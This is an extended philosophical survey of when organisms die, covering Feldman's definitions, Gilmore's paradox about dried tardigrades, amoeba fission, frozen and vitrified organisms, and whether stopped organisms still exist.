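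Hershenov objects to the weaker requirement that a thing dies when nobody has the technology to bring it back. On that view, two men in the same physical condition could differ, one dead in a poorly equipped hospital and the other alive in an advanced clinic. Gilmore adds a case in which only one civilization can revive a certain frozen organism, and a nuclear war destroys that civilization. The organism would then die in its freezer, though nothing had happened to it. The Deep Space case raises the same problem, with supernovas instead of a war.

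### Changes inside the organism

Delta was a problem because the change that made it impossible for it to live again took place far away. Feldman therefore requires the change to be internal. On his final definition, a thing dies at a moment if it has ceased to be alive by then and "internal changes occur" in it at that moment that make it physically impossible for it ever to live again. He thinks this "comes pretty close to solving the problem of suspended animation".

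The definition handles the cases so far well. Alpha shatters on Friday, which is certainly an internal change, so it plausibly dies on Friday. Delta undergoes no important internal change when the stars explode, so it doesn't die then. Whether it dies when the radiation arrives depends on whether the damage makes living again physically impossible or just very difficult.

Gilmore offers a more exact version, which replaces the talk of changes that make something impossible. An organism is hopeless if the laws of nature and what has happened inside it over some period up to now are enough, alone, to guarantee that it won't be alive later. It dies when it has ceased to be alive and becomes hopeless. Delta isn't hopeless when the stars explode, because a tardigrade with exactly the same internal history could revive somewhere safer. This version also seems to remove the difficulty about determinism.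 Even if everything that will happen to a frozen tardigrade is already fixed, its internal history doesn't fix it, because that history doesn't determine whether somebody will bring water.

The result is close to van Inwagen's distinction between suspended and disrupted lives. Both depend on what has happened to the organism's parts, and an organism that stays intact while it is stopped can start again. But van Inwagen uses his distinction to say when the organism at t3 is the one from t1, while Feldman wants to say when an organism has died. They also rule out a return for different reasons. Van Inwagen thinks a disrupted life can't restart, even if God puts every atom back, because the causal chain within the organism has broken. Feldman's definition relies on the laws of nature.

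Feldman worried about "the obscurity of the concepts of internality, physical impossibility, and life" in his definition. Gilmore doesn't find these concepts obscure, but he rejects the definition because a dead organism could perhaps be repaired and live again without violating the laws of nature.

Haji (1994), in *A Deadly Delight*, remarks that "suspended animation" is a misleading name, because something could come into existence already stopped, without ever having been animated. According to Feldman's definition, such a thing can't die, however thoroughly somebody smashes it, because it has never ceased to be alive. Gilmore thinks that it would die. He argues that if two frozen organisms go through the same internal changes, they shouldn't differ in whether they die, even if only one of them has ever lived. Dying without ever having lived is a strange sort of death, and people who don't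 share Gilmore's intuition can reasonably leave Feldman's definition as it is.

### Amoebas, mice and frog cells

Feldman raises a second problem for the standard analysis, one that doesn't involve suspended life. Fischer lists fission, in which a living thing divides, and metamorphosis alongside suspended animation as ways of ceasing to live without dying.

The best-known example of fission comes from Jay Rosenberg's book *Thinking Clearly About Death*, which Gilmore quotes. A healthy amoeba called Alvin lives in a drop of pond water through Tuesday, then divides at midnight into two amoebas, Amos and Ambrose. On Wednesday Alvin is no longer in the drop, so its life must have ended. But Alvin did not starve or dry up, and Rosenberg thinks it equally clear that Alvin did not die. Rosenberg still accepted the standard analysis, but Feldman, who agrees with him about Alvin, takes the amoeba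 to be a counterexample to it.

Not everybody agrees that Alvin stopped living without dying. One could say that Alvin still exists on Wednesday as Amos, though nothing seems to favor Amos over Ambrose. One could also say that two amoebas were in the same place all along and became distinguishable only at midnight. Hershenov finds it absurd to say that an amoeba has ceased to exist but isn't dead. Van Inwagen would agree at least that Alvin stopped living, since he holds that an amoeba's life ends when it divides.

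If Feldman is right about Alvin, his final definition has a problem. Alvin ceases to be alive at midnight, and the changes inside it at that moment seem to make it impossible for it ever to live again, since it will never exist again. So the definition implies that Alvin died. The requirement about internal changes does not prevent this, because the division is clearly an internal change.

Feldman first tries to solve the problem by adding that a thing doesn't die if it turns into one or more living things. He includes a similar clause for fusion because chlamydomonas, which are single-celled organisms, sometimes merge in pairs to form one new individual. He thinks the two that merge cease to be alive without dying.

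But suppose somebody puts a mouse into a "cell separator", a machine that grinds up mice but leaves all their cells alive. The mouse turns into many living things, so the added clause implies that it doesn't die, though it obviously does.

Perhaps, then, the things it turns into need to be living *organisms*. Amos and Ambrose are organisms and a mouse's cells are not, so this gives the right answers about Alvin and the mouse. Feldman's counterexample is a single frog cell that scientists are keeping alive in a laboratory. When the cell divides, it turns into two frog cells, neither of which is an organism, so the revised definition implies that the original cell died. But it divided just as the amoeba did, and if the amoeba didn't die, it is hard to believe that the frog cell did.

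At this point Feldman gives up and writes of fission and fusion, "I cannot explain the difference between their deathless forms and their deadly forms".

Edward Wierenga was more hopeful in a 1994 review of the book. He suggested that a dividing organism escapes death only if it turns into organisms, while a living thing that isn't an organism, such as a frog cell, escapes if it turns into living things of any kind. On this view, the mouse dies because it turns into a heap of things that aren't organisms. Gilmore doubts that this works, citing slime molds. In some species, independent single cells crawl together and form a slug, which moves as one body and responds to light as a unit. Some biologists call the slug an organism, and the cells began as organisms. If the slug and its cells are all organisms, a slug that goes through the cell separator turns into organisms, so Wierenga's rule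 implies that it doesn't die.

Gilmore suggests, roughly, that a division is deathless if it produces living things that weren't alive before. Amos and Ambrose are new, whereas the mouse's cells were alive all along. But if all of a rat's cells happened to divide just as it went through the machine, the living cells that came out would be new, and the rat would still be dead. So Gilmore excludes new things that came from the division of the victim's living parts. He isn't sure that even this is right. His rule implies that a slime mold slug dies if its cells crawl apart and go back to their independent lives, and he has no strong intuition about whether it does.

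A solution for amoebas wouldn't settle anything about frozen cats, because a frozen cat hasn't divided. But the amoeba case supports Feldman's general claim that ceasing to live and dying are different. Somebody who rejects his argument about tardigrades because they think a dry tardigrade is alive still has to explain what happens to Alvin.

Feldman concluded that nobody had a fully adequate definition of dying. In a passage that Fischer quotes, he says that death "looms large in our emotional lives", and yet "we really don't know precisely what death is". Fischer found Feldman's criticisms of rival definitions especially penetrating, and he describes what Feldman offers instead as a conceptual scheme. Even if we can't define these notions fully, we can give them some definite content by saying how they are related.

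### What it is to be dead

Dying happens at a moment, but things stay dead for a long time, and Feldman defines "dead" separately. His definition uses the verb "die", so any uncertainty about dying also applies to it. The definition can still be right or wrong about how dying and being dead are related.

Whether something is dead depends partly on its past. Gilmore imagines that the curators of Lenin's mausoleum display a molecule-for-molecule copy of his body while the original is away for maintenance. The copy isn't dead, because it never died. This example assumes that the original body is Lenin, as Feldman thinks, since he denies that things generally cease to exist when they die. Haji would disagree about the copy, because he thinks that God could create a person who was dead from the start.

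Rosenberg proposed that to be dead is simply to have died. Feldman objects that anyone who died and came back to life would then be both dead and alive, which is impossible. He defines a thing as dead at a given time if it died earlier and has not been alive since, including at that time.

This definition leaves it open whether the dead can live again. Feldman wants to be neutral on that question and says he has no clear intuitions about it. But it is hard to see how he can stay neutral and also accept his final definition of dying. Under that definition, a death makes it physically impossible for the organism ever to live again, so the dead can come back only if something breaks the laws of nature. This may suit people who believe in resurrection, since they expect a miracle. It won't suit somebody who hopes that doctors will one day repair and restart a fresh corpse, because if the doctors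 succeeded without breaking the laws of nature, the definition would imply that the patient hadn't been dead. Feldman proposed the definition of dying only tentatively, so he could give it up and stay neutral.

In 2007 Gilmore published an objection to the definition of "dead" that again involves freezing. Feldman allows organisms to go from being alive to being neither alive nor dead, as the tardigrade does when it dries out. If the dead can live again, he also allows organisms to go directly from being dead to being alive. Gilmore thinks Feldman should then also allow them to go from being dead to being neither.

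In a hypothetical case, an organism called Beta dies of old age and begins to decay. Scientists freeze the remains and, while they are frozen, reverse the damage molecule by molecule. Beta is then exactly like Gamma, an organism that went into suspended animation in the normal way and never died. Both need only thawing to live again. If Gamma is neither alive nor dead, it is natural to say the same of Beta, which is no longer in the condition of a corpse. But Beta died and has not been alive since, so it is still dead according to Feldman's definition.

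Feldman could insist that Beta's history makes it dead until it thaws, just as history distinguishes Lenin from his copy. But Lenin's history matters because it includes a death that nothing has undone. The scientists have undone all the damage to Beta, and it would be odd to call one of two perfectly matching frozen animals a corpse and say the other is merely waiting.

Gilmore therefore changes the last part of the definition, so that a thing is dead if it has died and has not since regained the capacity to live. On this version, Beta stops being dead at some point during the repair, while it is still frozen and not yet living again.

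## Alive, dead or neither: the dispute over stopped organisms since 1995

Feldman's argument needs a dry tardigrade to be neither alive nor dead. Philosophers have disputed both halves of that claim since at least 1995, when Ingmar Persson published an article about what is mysterious in death. Gilmore, in *What it is to die*, turns the disagreement into a paradox. Suppose that a tardigrade called Grady has dried out, that its metabolism has stopped completely, and that in a few months it will be walking about again. Now consider three propositions:

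1. While it is dry, Grady isn't alive.
2. While it is dry, Grady isn't dead either.
3. Whatever exists must be one or the other, dead or alive.

The three propositions can't all be true, though each is tempting. Grady isn't moving, growing, eating or metabolizing, so it doesn't seem to be alive. It isn't badly damaged and will live again, so it doesn't seem to be dead. And it is natural to think that "dead" just means "not alive".

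Steven Luper holds that a stopped organism is still alive, while Jack Wilson holds that it is already dead. Spallanzani sometimes wrote as if such organisms were dead, for example in a passage that Nautilus quotes about "an animal, which revives after death". The view that a stopped organism is neither alive nor dead has the most defenders, including Michael Wreen, Feldman, Persson, the biologist James Clegg, Christopher Belshaw, David DeGrazia and Gilmore. Polytechnique Insights describes cryptobiosis as latent life, as a form of temporary death and as a third state.

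Gilmore gives up the third proposition, as his remark about his wallet would suggest. But the tempting principle is only that a thing that was once alive, and still exists, must be either alive or dead. Neither the wallet nor Alvin the amoeba is an exception to this, because the wallet was never alive and Alvin no longer exists after dividing. Gilmore would probably call the restricted principle ad hoc, and perhaps it is, but the only obvious exceptions to it are stopped organisms themselves. So we still need good reasons to think that Grady isn't dead and that it isn't alive.

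It is easier to show that Grady isn't dead. As Gilmore points out, a frozen tardigrade still has its head, legs, brain and other organs, and its cells presumably still have their membranes, nuclei and most of their large molecules. It needs warmth and water to live again, but no repairs. Gilmore concludes that it is definitely not dead, and not even a borderline case, just as a red shirt is definitely not green. Wilson could reply that being dead is simply no longer living. But then adding water could bring the dead back to life, and we would need a new word to distinguish tardigrades that water can revive from those it can't.

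That leaves the question of whether Grady is alive, which depends partly on biology.

### How completely an organism can stop

The paradox assumes that Grady's metabolism has stopped rather than slowed greatly. The best evidence that this can happen comes from extreme cold. In the early 1950s Paul Becquerel cooled dried tardigrades to between 0.008 and 0.047 degrees above absolute zero and revived them after about two hours.

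Lee, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Entanglement between superconducting qubits and a tardigrade*, kept a dried tardigrade in a near vacuum, less than a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, for 420 hours. After they warmed it and put it in water, it became active again. Their main interest was in quantum physics, but they also concluded that cryptobiosis is "truly ametabolic", because no chemical reaction can go on in molecules that have cooled to their lowest energy states. This conclusion rests on one animal and on an inference from the temperature, since nobody measured the animal's chemistry. Still, the inference that it wasn't metabolizing at that temperature is a good one.

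At room temperature the evidence is less direct. The biologist David Wharton describes one of the most sensitive tests, in which researchers feed an organism glucose containing radioactive carbon. If the organism uses the glucose as fuel, it gives off radioactive carbon dioxide, which instruments can measure. The test can detect metabolism at 0.01 percent of the normal rate, but it has detected none in dried roundworms.

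This still leaves some room for a very slow metabolism. At 0.01 percent of the normal rate, an organism would take about 27 years to get through one day's worth of metabolism, and the test might not detect anything slower. The roundworms from the Siberian permafrost suggest that some animals get much closer to a complete stop than the glucose test can show. Over 46,000 years, even 0.01 percent of the normal rate would add up to more than four and a half years of normal metabolism without food, which is probably far more than a tiny worm's reserves could sustain. Those worms were frozen, though, so they are weak evidence about warm, dry ones.

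Clegg gives a different argument, based on water content. Many animals that tolerate drying can survive with only about 0.1 grams of water per gram of dry weight. Clegg says calculations show that this is too little to surround the proteins in their cells with water, which metabolism requires. He admits that some chemical reactions continue in a dry animal at ordinary temperatures, but he doesn't count them as metabolism. He thinks a metabolism must consist of sequences of reactions that the cell controls, and that these must take energy from the environment and use it to build things.

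Some biologists are less sure that everything stops. In *How to Survive without Water*, a review of how baker's yeast tolerates drying, Robison, Ren and Zhang (2024) describe metabolism in dried yeast as minimal, not absent. They report that enzymes stay active for up to half a year, slowly digesting a sugar called trehalose, and they think this probably supplies energy that keeps the cells alive. But they also report that yeast cells survive drying for longer if they lack the genes for these enzymes. This counts against the idea that trehalose is vital fuel, although Robison and colleagues suggest that such cells may use other fuel and keep the trehalose to protect their proteins and membranes. Clegg could reply that the digestion is the kind of stray reaction he had in mind, caused by leftover enzymes in otherwise inactive cells.

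Bacteria may be an exception. *Let's Dry up and Survive Together*, a 2026 paper on tardigrades and their microbes, reports that dried bacteria and similar cells seem to keep up a detectable metabolism, and that many switch to a slower form of it instead of shutting down. If so, they are dormant in Keilin's sense and alive on any view. But the paradox arises if even one organism stops completely, and the tardigrade that Lee and colleagues cooled almost certainly did.

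None of these organisms is much like a cat, but results from 2026 bring the imaginary cat slightly closer to being possible. *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* (German, Akdaş and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on slices of adult mouse brain, each about a third of a millimeter thick, that included the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Ice would have torn the tissue apart, so the researchers replaced much of its water with chemicals that made it set like glass. They cooled the slices to −196 degrees Celsius, a temperature at which they say molecules in the glass no longer move about, and kept them in cold storage for up to seven days.

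After rewarming, the slices consumed about three quarters as much oxygen as fresh ones. Slices exposed to the chemicals but not the deep cooling did about as badly, so the chemicals seem to have caused most of the damage. The rewarmed neurons could fire and pass signals to one another again. Intense stimulation also strengthened their connections, a lasting change that neuroscientists associate with learning. In one pathway the signal grew by 38 percent, compared with 58 percent in fresh tissue. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only seven or eight slices in each group, a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

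German and colleagues also tried whole brains, left in the skull and stored at −140 degrades for between one and eight days. Only one of three attempts with their final method produced tissue they could study. Nobody revived a mouse, and the slices would have deteriorated within 10 to 15 hours. The experiments therefore show that a mammal's brain tissue can stop and start again, but not that a whole mammal can.

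*Cryopreservation of human cortical organoids using vitrification* (2026) has a similar result for organoids, small clusters of human brain cells grown in a laboratory. After rewarming, their electrical activity was much like that of organoids that had never been cooled, and preliminary evidence suggests they can be stored for over a year.

Biologists have also done this to whole animals, though very small ones. In *Steps Toward Vitrification and Banking of Coral Larvae Using Field‐Friendly Cryomesh Technology*, Henley, Daly and colleagues (2026) cooled the larvae of various corals on a metal mesh until they turned to glass. Larvae of most species moved briefly after rewarming, but only the larvae of two species, the smallest, survived in good numbers and were still swimming a day later.

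### Whether a thing can be alive while it does nothing

Even if Grady's metabolism has stopped, it doesn't yet follow that Grady isn't alive. To reach that conclusion, Gilmore uses what this report calls the activity view of life and Gilmore calls Activism. Roughly, to be alive is to be using matter and energy from one's surroundings to maintain oneself. Gilmore adds that a living thing must actually be undergoing the vital processes appropriate to it, and that these may differ from one thing to another. An adult human may need a working brain to count as alive, for example, while an early embryo has no brain and can be alive without one.

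He calls his argument the No Metabolism Argument. It has three premises:

1. Stopped organisms are not metabolizing.
2. Things that are not metabolizing are not undergoing the relevant vital processes.
3. Things that are not undergoing those processes are not alive.

If all three premises are true, Grady isn't alive. The cold tardigrades, the glucose test and Clegg's calculation support the first premise. Gilmore relies mainly on experience for the second. We have seen many things that maintain themselves and metabolize, but we have never seen anything maintain itself without metabolizing. The third premise follows from the activity view, so it won't persuade anyone who doesn't already accept that view.

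Luper doesn't accept it. He holds what Gilmore calls Capacitism, or the capacity view, on which a thing is alive if it is undergoing the vital processes or is capable of undergoing them. Grady is clearly capable of them, since it will resume them as soon as it gets wet. So defenders of the capacity view can accept the biologists' findings and the first two premises, and deny the third. Gilmore says that van Inwagen holds a similar view, but this isn't quite right. Van Inwagen thought the frozen cat might be alive because something was still going on in it, at the level of electrons. That sounds more like an activity view with a very low threshold for activity.

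More measurements won't settle this, as Gilmore recognizes. He quotes the biologist John Maynard Smith, who said that a freeze-dried insect is not alive, though it was before and may be again. Gilmore agrees that it isn't alive, but he points out that Maynard Smith and Clegg assume a thing has to be active to be alive. Luper knows the same facts and disagrees. Van Inwagen doubted that much was at stake. He wrote that people who insist the frozen cat isn't alive are proposing to sharpen the meaning of "alive", as he was, rather than misusing the word.

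Gilmore tries to do better with an analogy. He says that a thing is alive exactly when it is living, and that living is relevantly like digesting, photosynthesizing and breathing, which all require activity. An empty stomach isn't digesting, even if it could digest a meal. Likewise, a thing that could live but isn't undergoing any vital processes isn't living, and so it isn't alive.

He calls this "far from being a knock-down argument". It is only as strong as the likeness between living and breathing, and Luper can choose other comparisons. A snake is venomous while it sleeps, and a rabbit is fertile while it is eating grass. These are biological properties too, and an animal can have them without doing anything. The two sides disagree roughly about whether being alive is more like breathing or more like being venomous. The analogy with breathing helps if you already find "living" the more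 basic word, since it has the form of a verb for doing something.

Defenders of the capacity view can also keep all or most of the standard analysis of death, while defenders of the activity view need a separate account of dying. But defenders of the activity view don't have to call a tardigrade alive when, as far as we can tell, nothing is happening in it that doesn't also happen in a stone.

Gilmore suggests that the choice of word matters less for practical questions than we might think. Suppose a hospital has a patient in cryptobiosis who once agreed to donate organs after death. Taking the organs now would presumably be just as wrong as taking them from a living patient, even if this patient isn't alive. So perhaps what matters morally is whether somebody is dead, and Luper and Gilmore agree that this patient isn't.

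### Dying as the loss of a capacity

They can also agree about when a stopped organism dies. Persson proposed in 1995 that a thing dies when it loses the capacity to live. Gilmore's similar proposal, which he calls Neutral Incapacitation, is neutral between the two views of life. On this proposal, a thing dies when it ceases to be either undergoing the vital processes or capable of undergoing them.

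A tardigrade called Greta dries out, revives when it gets wet, and is later crushed by a falling rock. Drying out stops Greta's vital processes but doesn't kill it, because it can still resume them. Greta dies under the rock, when it loses both the processes and the capacity for them. Luper can say that Greta was alive until then, and Gilmore can say that it was alive, then neither alive nor dead, then alive again, but they give the same account of its death. The proposal also sensibly implies that Alpha, which froze on Monday and shattered on Friday, died on Friday, because it kept its capacity to live until then.

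Gilmore rejects Neutral Incapacitation as it stands, for reasons that he says have nothing to do with these cases, and refers readers to repairs he has suggested elsewhere. Division is a problem for it. When Alvin divides, it presumably loses every capacity, including the capacity to live, so Neutral Incapacitation implies that it dies. Persson added a separate clause to deal with division. Gilmore also mentions a time traveler who disappears in 2010 and reappears in 2076. In between, nobody is there to be capable of anything, yet it seems wrong to say that the traveler died in 2010.

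For frozen and dried organisms, though, Gilmore thinks the proposal is about right, provided that we know what "capable" means.

### Two people in an icy lake

Perhaps a stopped organism is capable of living if the technology exists to restart it. Gilmore tests this with two imagined accidents. In 1920 his great-grandfather falls into an icy lake and his vital processes stop. In 2020 the same thing happens to Gilmore. The two men are alike atom for atom from the moment they fall in until five minutes after they are pulled out. Their processes can start again, but only with technology that didn't exist before the 1970s.

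On this reading of "capable", Gilmore, unlike his great-grandfather, still has the capacity to live when he comes out of the lake. So the great-grandfather has died and Gilmore hasn't, although their bodies don't differ. Gilmore finds this unacceptable because he thinks the capacity to live is internal, meaning that whether something has it depends only on the laws of physics and on what is going on inside the thing at about that time. Having a mass of two kilograms is internal in this sense, but being in the path of a falling boulder isn't.

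Hershenov had made much the same complaint in 2003 about legal and medical definitions as well as philosophical ones. A model statute that Gilmore quotes counts a person as dead after the "irreversible cessation" either of circulation and breathing or of all functions of the entire brain. Hershenov argues that no definition of death should depend on whether doctors can reverse the condition. He imagines a future in which hospitals freeze nearly everybody whose heart has stopped, in the hope of curing them centuries later. If death has to be irreversible, and the cures are possible, then millions or even billions of people will spend centuries in freezers without being dead. The only certain deaths will be those that leave nothing to freeze, such as deaths in explosions.

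Hershenov objects to the possible reply that a frozen person is alive if somebody will revive them and dead if nobody will, because it makes a person's present condition depend on a later event. Later events can determine whether a battle was the first of a world war, but not whether it took place.

The limits of what doctors can reverse have also kept changing. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* (2025) discusses experiments in which researchers restored metabolism in the brains of butchered pigs, hours after the animals had died, by pumping a nutrient fluid through the blood vessels. Samples of neurons could still fire. The researchers prevented the brain-wide activity that goes with consciousness and kept anesthetics ready in case it began, so nobody knows how much more they could have restored. It would be odd to conclude from these results that the pigs hadn't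 died at the slaughterhouse.

Hershenov prefers Lawrence Becker's idea that a human being is dead once the body can't restart its vital functions by itself. If a wave sweeps a sailor overboard and his heart and lungs stop, but they start again by themselves after the current throws him onto the beach, he was never dead. But the people in the freezers are dead, and so is a patient whose heart can start only with paramedics' help. Hershenov accepts that, on this view, thousands of people come back from the dead every day. He also thinks it can be wrong to take a dead person's organs, since some of the dead could live again.

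This proposal passes the test of the lake because it gives both men the same status. If neither can restart without help, both are dead, and modern medicine brings one of them back. Hershenov is writing only about humans, but his view has a stranger consequence if we extend it to the animals in this report. A dry tardigrade probably wouldn't be dead, since rain will revive it without a doctor, much as the beach revived the sailor. The frozen cat, which may need a shock to its heart, would be dead. Yet the two animals could be equally intact, and it is hard to believe that whether an animal is dead depends on whether it needs water or a small electric shock.

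### The damaged bacterium

On a second reading of "capable", technology is irrelevant, and an organism is capable of living again unless everything that has happened so far, together with the laws of nature, rules it out. This reading fails for the same reason that Delta's supernovas illustrated, since an organism under a falling block of granite would lose the capacity to live before the rock touched it.

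The obvious remedy is to consider only the organism's own condition. On this third reading, a thing is capable of living unless something inside it, together with the laws of nature, rules out its ever living again. Persson accepted this, and Feldman's final definition comes to much the same. Gilmore rejects it because of a bacterium that he calls Beta. (It has nothing to do with the organism of the same name that scientists repaired in his earlier case.)

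Beta is alive and then freezes. While it is frozen, its cell membrane stays whole, but its chromosome breaks into several pieces, as do many of its proteins and the structures that make them. Before the damage, Beta would have returned to normal if thawed and left alone, but now it would rot. Gilmore thinks Beta died when the damage occurred. But presumably no law of nature prevents some very advanced technology from putting its molecules back in order. If so, nothing inside Beta rules out its living again, and on the third reading it is still capable of living and hasn't died.

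He admits that he can't prove such repairs are physically possible, but he would be surprised if they weren't, which seems right. The third reading would then apply to far more than bacteria. Lenin's embalmed body might be physically repairable too, but Gilmore is sure that Lenin died in 1924 regardless. If we combine this reading with the capacity view of life, on which whatever is capable of living is alive, Lenin might be alive as well.

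### A computer that is switched off

Gilmore doesn't offer a fourth definition. He says what the capacity isn't, admits that he can't define it in simpler terms, and remarks that "all accounts have to stop somewhere". On his account, active and stopped organisms have the capacity, while rocks and Lenin don't. It is internal, and once lost it is hard, if not impossible, to regain without advanced technology. A thing can also lose the capacity while it remains physically possible for that thing to live again.

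He then compares a stopped organism with a car or a computer that is "turned off but in perfect working order" and will run in response to the right stimulus. An organism with Beta's injuries is like a broken computer, which has lost the capacity to run, though somebody may be able to mend it. So dying is for organisms roughly what breaking is for machines, and switching a machine off doesn't break it, even if nobody ever switches it on again.

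The comparison also helps Gilmore distinguish stopped organisms from patients whose brains have stopped working while a ventilator keeps them breathing. In his view, a stopped organism is neither alive nor dead because it has an ability that it isn't using. The patient on the ventilator is already doing everything the body can still do, including circulating blood and fighting infections. Gilmore therefore thinks such a patient is either alive or dead, although his account doesn't determine which.

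The comparison with switched-off computers doesn't make "capable" precise, which worries Gilmore himself. A historian who finds a 200-year-old gun in good condition can truly say that it is capable of firing. An instructor teaching gun safety can truly say that the same gun isn't, because nobody has cocked it. What counts as a capacity seems to depend on who is speaking and why, but Gilmore doesn't think that dying depends on such things. He suspects that there are many slightly different capacities, some more robust than others, and that nothing singles out one of them as the one whose loss is death.

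Gilmore insists that the men in the lake have the same status, but he doesn't say whether both have died or neither has. The answer depends on what being capable of living means. If it means that they would recover when warmed and otherwise left alone, as Beta would have before the damage, then both lost the capacity in the water, since they need modern equipment to restart. If it means only that nothing in them needs repair, both may still have it. Similarly, someone deciding whether to throw away a laptop with an empty battery would say that it can run, while someone who needs it on a train would say that it can't.

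## Whether an organism exists while its life is stopped, from 1992 on

A precise definition of "capable" would help to decide whether a stopped organism is alive, dead or neither, but not whether it exists. These questions are easy to confuse because an active animal, such as a purring cat, obviously both exists and is alive.

Gilmore assumes that whatever is alive at a time is also present then, and he takes everyone in the debate to agree. So if Luper is right that a dry tardigrade is alive, it exists while it is dry. If it isn't alive, that doesn't settle whether it exists. Gilmore thinks it isn't alive but still exists, while other philosophers agree that it isn't alive but think it doesn't exist either.

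Learning that the tardigrade was dead would not help settle whether it was still there either, because "dead" can be true of something that is gone. Socrates is dead, and also famous, although he is almost certainly not present anywhere now. Philosophers also disagree about whether something that has died can still be there for a while as a corpse.

### Going out of existence and coming back

In 1997 Joshua Hoffman and Gary Rosenkrantz argued that living things cease to exist when they enter suspended animation and begin to exist again when they revive. They call this intermittent existence. Gilmore, who reports their view in a note, says they agree with Maynard Smith that a freeze-dried insect isn't alive.

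The case for this view starts from van Inwagen's question about what makes many particles into one thing. If the answer is that they cooperate in keeping an organism going, nothing seems to unite them once the organism stops. The particles in a dry tardigrade still stick together, but so do those in a grain of sand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ordinary Objects* lists Hoffman and Rosenkrantz among the philosophers who deny that most ordinary objects exist but make an exception for organisms. If the reason for the exception is what organisms do, it would be awkward to extend it to an organism that is doing nothing. Without the addition he made for the frozen cat, van Inwagen's own answer on composition leads to much the same conclusion.

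The obvious objection to Hoffman and Rosenkrantz's view that a frozen cat no longer exists is that the body in the freezer still has whiskers, a brain and four legs, and weighs what the cat weighed. They can accept everything we can see or measure, since they can say that the particles are all still there, arranged as a cat and weighing the same. But going out of existence is about as drastic a thing as can happen to an animal, and on their view some warmth is enough to reverse it.

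The view also applies to real cases. Francescotti (2018), in *Surviving death*, quotes Feldman's description of how laboratories store microorganisms. Technicians flood them with glycerol, which keeps ice crystals from bursting the cells, cool them gradually, and keep them in liquid nitrogen at −196 degrees Celsius. Clinics freeze human embryos in the same way and later implant them. If Hoffman and Rosenkrantz are right, and the embryos' lives have really stopped, then the clinic's freezer contains no embryos. Assuming that a child who grew from one of these embryos is the same organism as the embryo, the child existed for a few days, then didn't exist for perhaps several years, and then existed again. Francescotti finds it implausible that organisms go out of existence when they are frozen this way.

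A defender could accept this consequence as merely surprising. It is harder to explain why the revived animal is the old one and not a new one exactly like it. The natural explanation is that its particles stayed in place while it was dry or frozen, so its later activity grew out of its earlier activity. But if the undisturbed arrangement is enough to link the animal before and after the gap, why isn't it enough to keep the animal in existence in between? Someone might reply that when a repairer takes a watch apart, the scattered parts link the watch before with the watch after, though arguably there is no watch in the meantime. But the frozen cat, unlike the watch, was never in pieces.

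Metabolism can also slow gradually. A dormant tardigrade whose metabolism runs at a hundred-thousandth of its normal rate is still alive, so on this view it exists. If that last trace of activity stops, the animal stops existing, though the test with radioactive glucose couldn't detect the difference.

### Whether there are dead animals

Feldman coined the name Termination Thesis for the claim that a living thing ceases to exist when it dies, and in 1992 he rejected the claim. The strict life condition implies this thesis, since an organism that exists only while its life is going on can't exist as a corpse. So if there are dead animals, the strict life condition is false. But the Termination Thesis doesn't imply the strict life condition. Luper, for example, accepts it and thinks that stopped organisms are alive. One could also accept the thesis and say that a stopped organism still exists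 because it hasn't died, even though it isn't alive.

People who accept the thesis have to say what is lying in Lenin's mausoleum. According to Gilmore, they can say that it is a human-shaped object that came into existence when Lenin died, or that it is only some particles arranged like a corpse. Van Inwagen takes the second option. His view of composition implies that there is no corpse, and therefore no dead Lenin, so he needs no separate argument about death. But this gives people who reject his view of composition no reason to believe the thesis.

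In *Animalism and the Corpse Problem* (2004), Eric Olson compares a corpse to a marble statue, which keeps its shape because its materials are stable. He thinks a living organism is more like a fountain, since matter flows through it. The organism keeps its form only by repairing damage, removing waste and digesting food. Olson thinks having a life distinguishes organisms from everything else. If an organism can't become something other than an organism, the conditions for its persistence should have something to do with its life. He proposes that an organism stops existing when its life "ceases and cannot be restarted", which is also when it dies.

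The frozen cat is a difficult case for Olson. A cat near absolute zero keeps its shape as a statue does, because its materials are stable, so the comparison suggests that it belongs with the corpses. But its life can restart, so under the proposal it hasn't perished. Olson admits that deaths involving freezing are "especially problematic", though he thinks this shows only that there are borderline cases.

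His other argument challenges those who think an organism can persist without its life to say what it takes for it to persist. Some philosophers have suggested that an animal lasts as long as its particles owe their arrangement to the activities of its life. Olson asks us to imagine an animal that dies and burns to ashes, except for one finger. The particles in the finger still owe their arrangement to the animal's life, so the suggestion implies that the animal is now a finger. We could require the survivor to keep most of the animal's particles, but living animals replace their particles all the time and can survive the loss of many parts. We could instead require the survivor to be an organism, but then we would need to know what makes a lifeless thing an organism. If the answer is that it used to be alive, we would still need to know which lifeless things used to be alive.

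People who accept the Termination Thesis and also believe in corpses must explain where the corpse comes from. If it was there before the death, then a living cat shares its place and its matter with a second thing, the body that will become its corpse. Olson worries about this mainly in the case of people. He is an animalist, meaning he thinks each of us is a human animal. He argues that there is an animal in your chair thinking your thoughts, and that if you weren't that animal, there would be two thinkers in the chair and you could never know which one you were. His critics reply that your body is there too, and should be thinking the same thoughts. They argue that if the animal ceases to exist at death and the body doesn't, the two are different things, and you can't know that you are the animal.

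Olson answers that the critics need the body to survive death and the animal not to, and that these two claims are hard to hold together. The reason for thinking that the animal can't survive is that living things and corpses persist in such different ways, and this is just as good a reason for thinking that the corpse is a new object. If the difference doesn't prevent a living body from becoming a corpse, it doesn't prevent an animal from becoming one either, and then the body is the animal. In either case there is only one thinker in the chair.

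This seems right, and it raises a problem for anyone who believes that corpses exist and that the cat stops existing when it freezes. They should presumably say that a new, cat-shaped object comes into existence in the freezer and stops existing when it thaws. Hoffman and Rosenkrantz can probably avoid this conclusion by denying that there is any such object.

### Frogs, cakes and broken watches

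Feldman's case against the thesis relies largely on how we talk and think about dead animals. According to Francescotti, Feldman finds it highly implausible to deny that the dead frogs in a biology class once ate flies and dozed on lily pads. If you pointed at a dead tree in the yard and said it had never been alive, people would think you were confused.

This is decent evidence about what we ordinarily believe, but it is easy to resist, as Feldman admits. A defender of the thesis can say that the thing on the dissecting table is the remains of something that ate flies. Feldman also says that nothing seems to start or stop existing when somebody dies. Hershenov replies that a great deal is happening inside the body then, so we shouldn't expect to see the change from outside. The fact that biologists learn about frogs from dead ones doesn't help the case against the thesis either, since they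 also learn about animals from footprints and nests.

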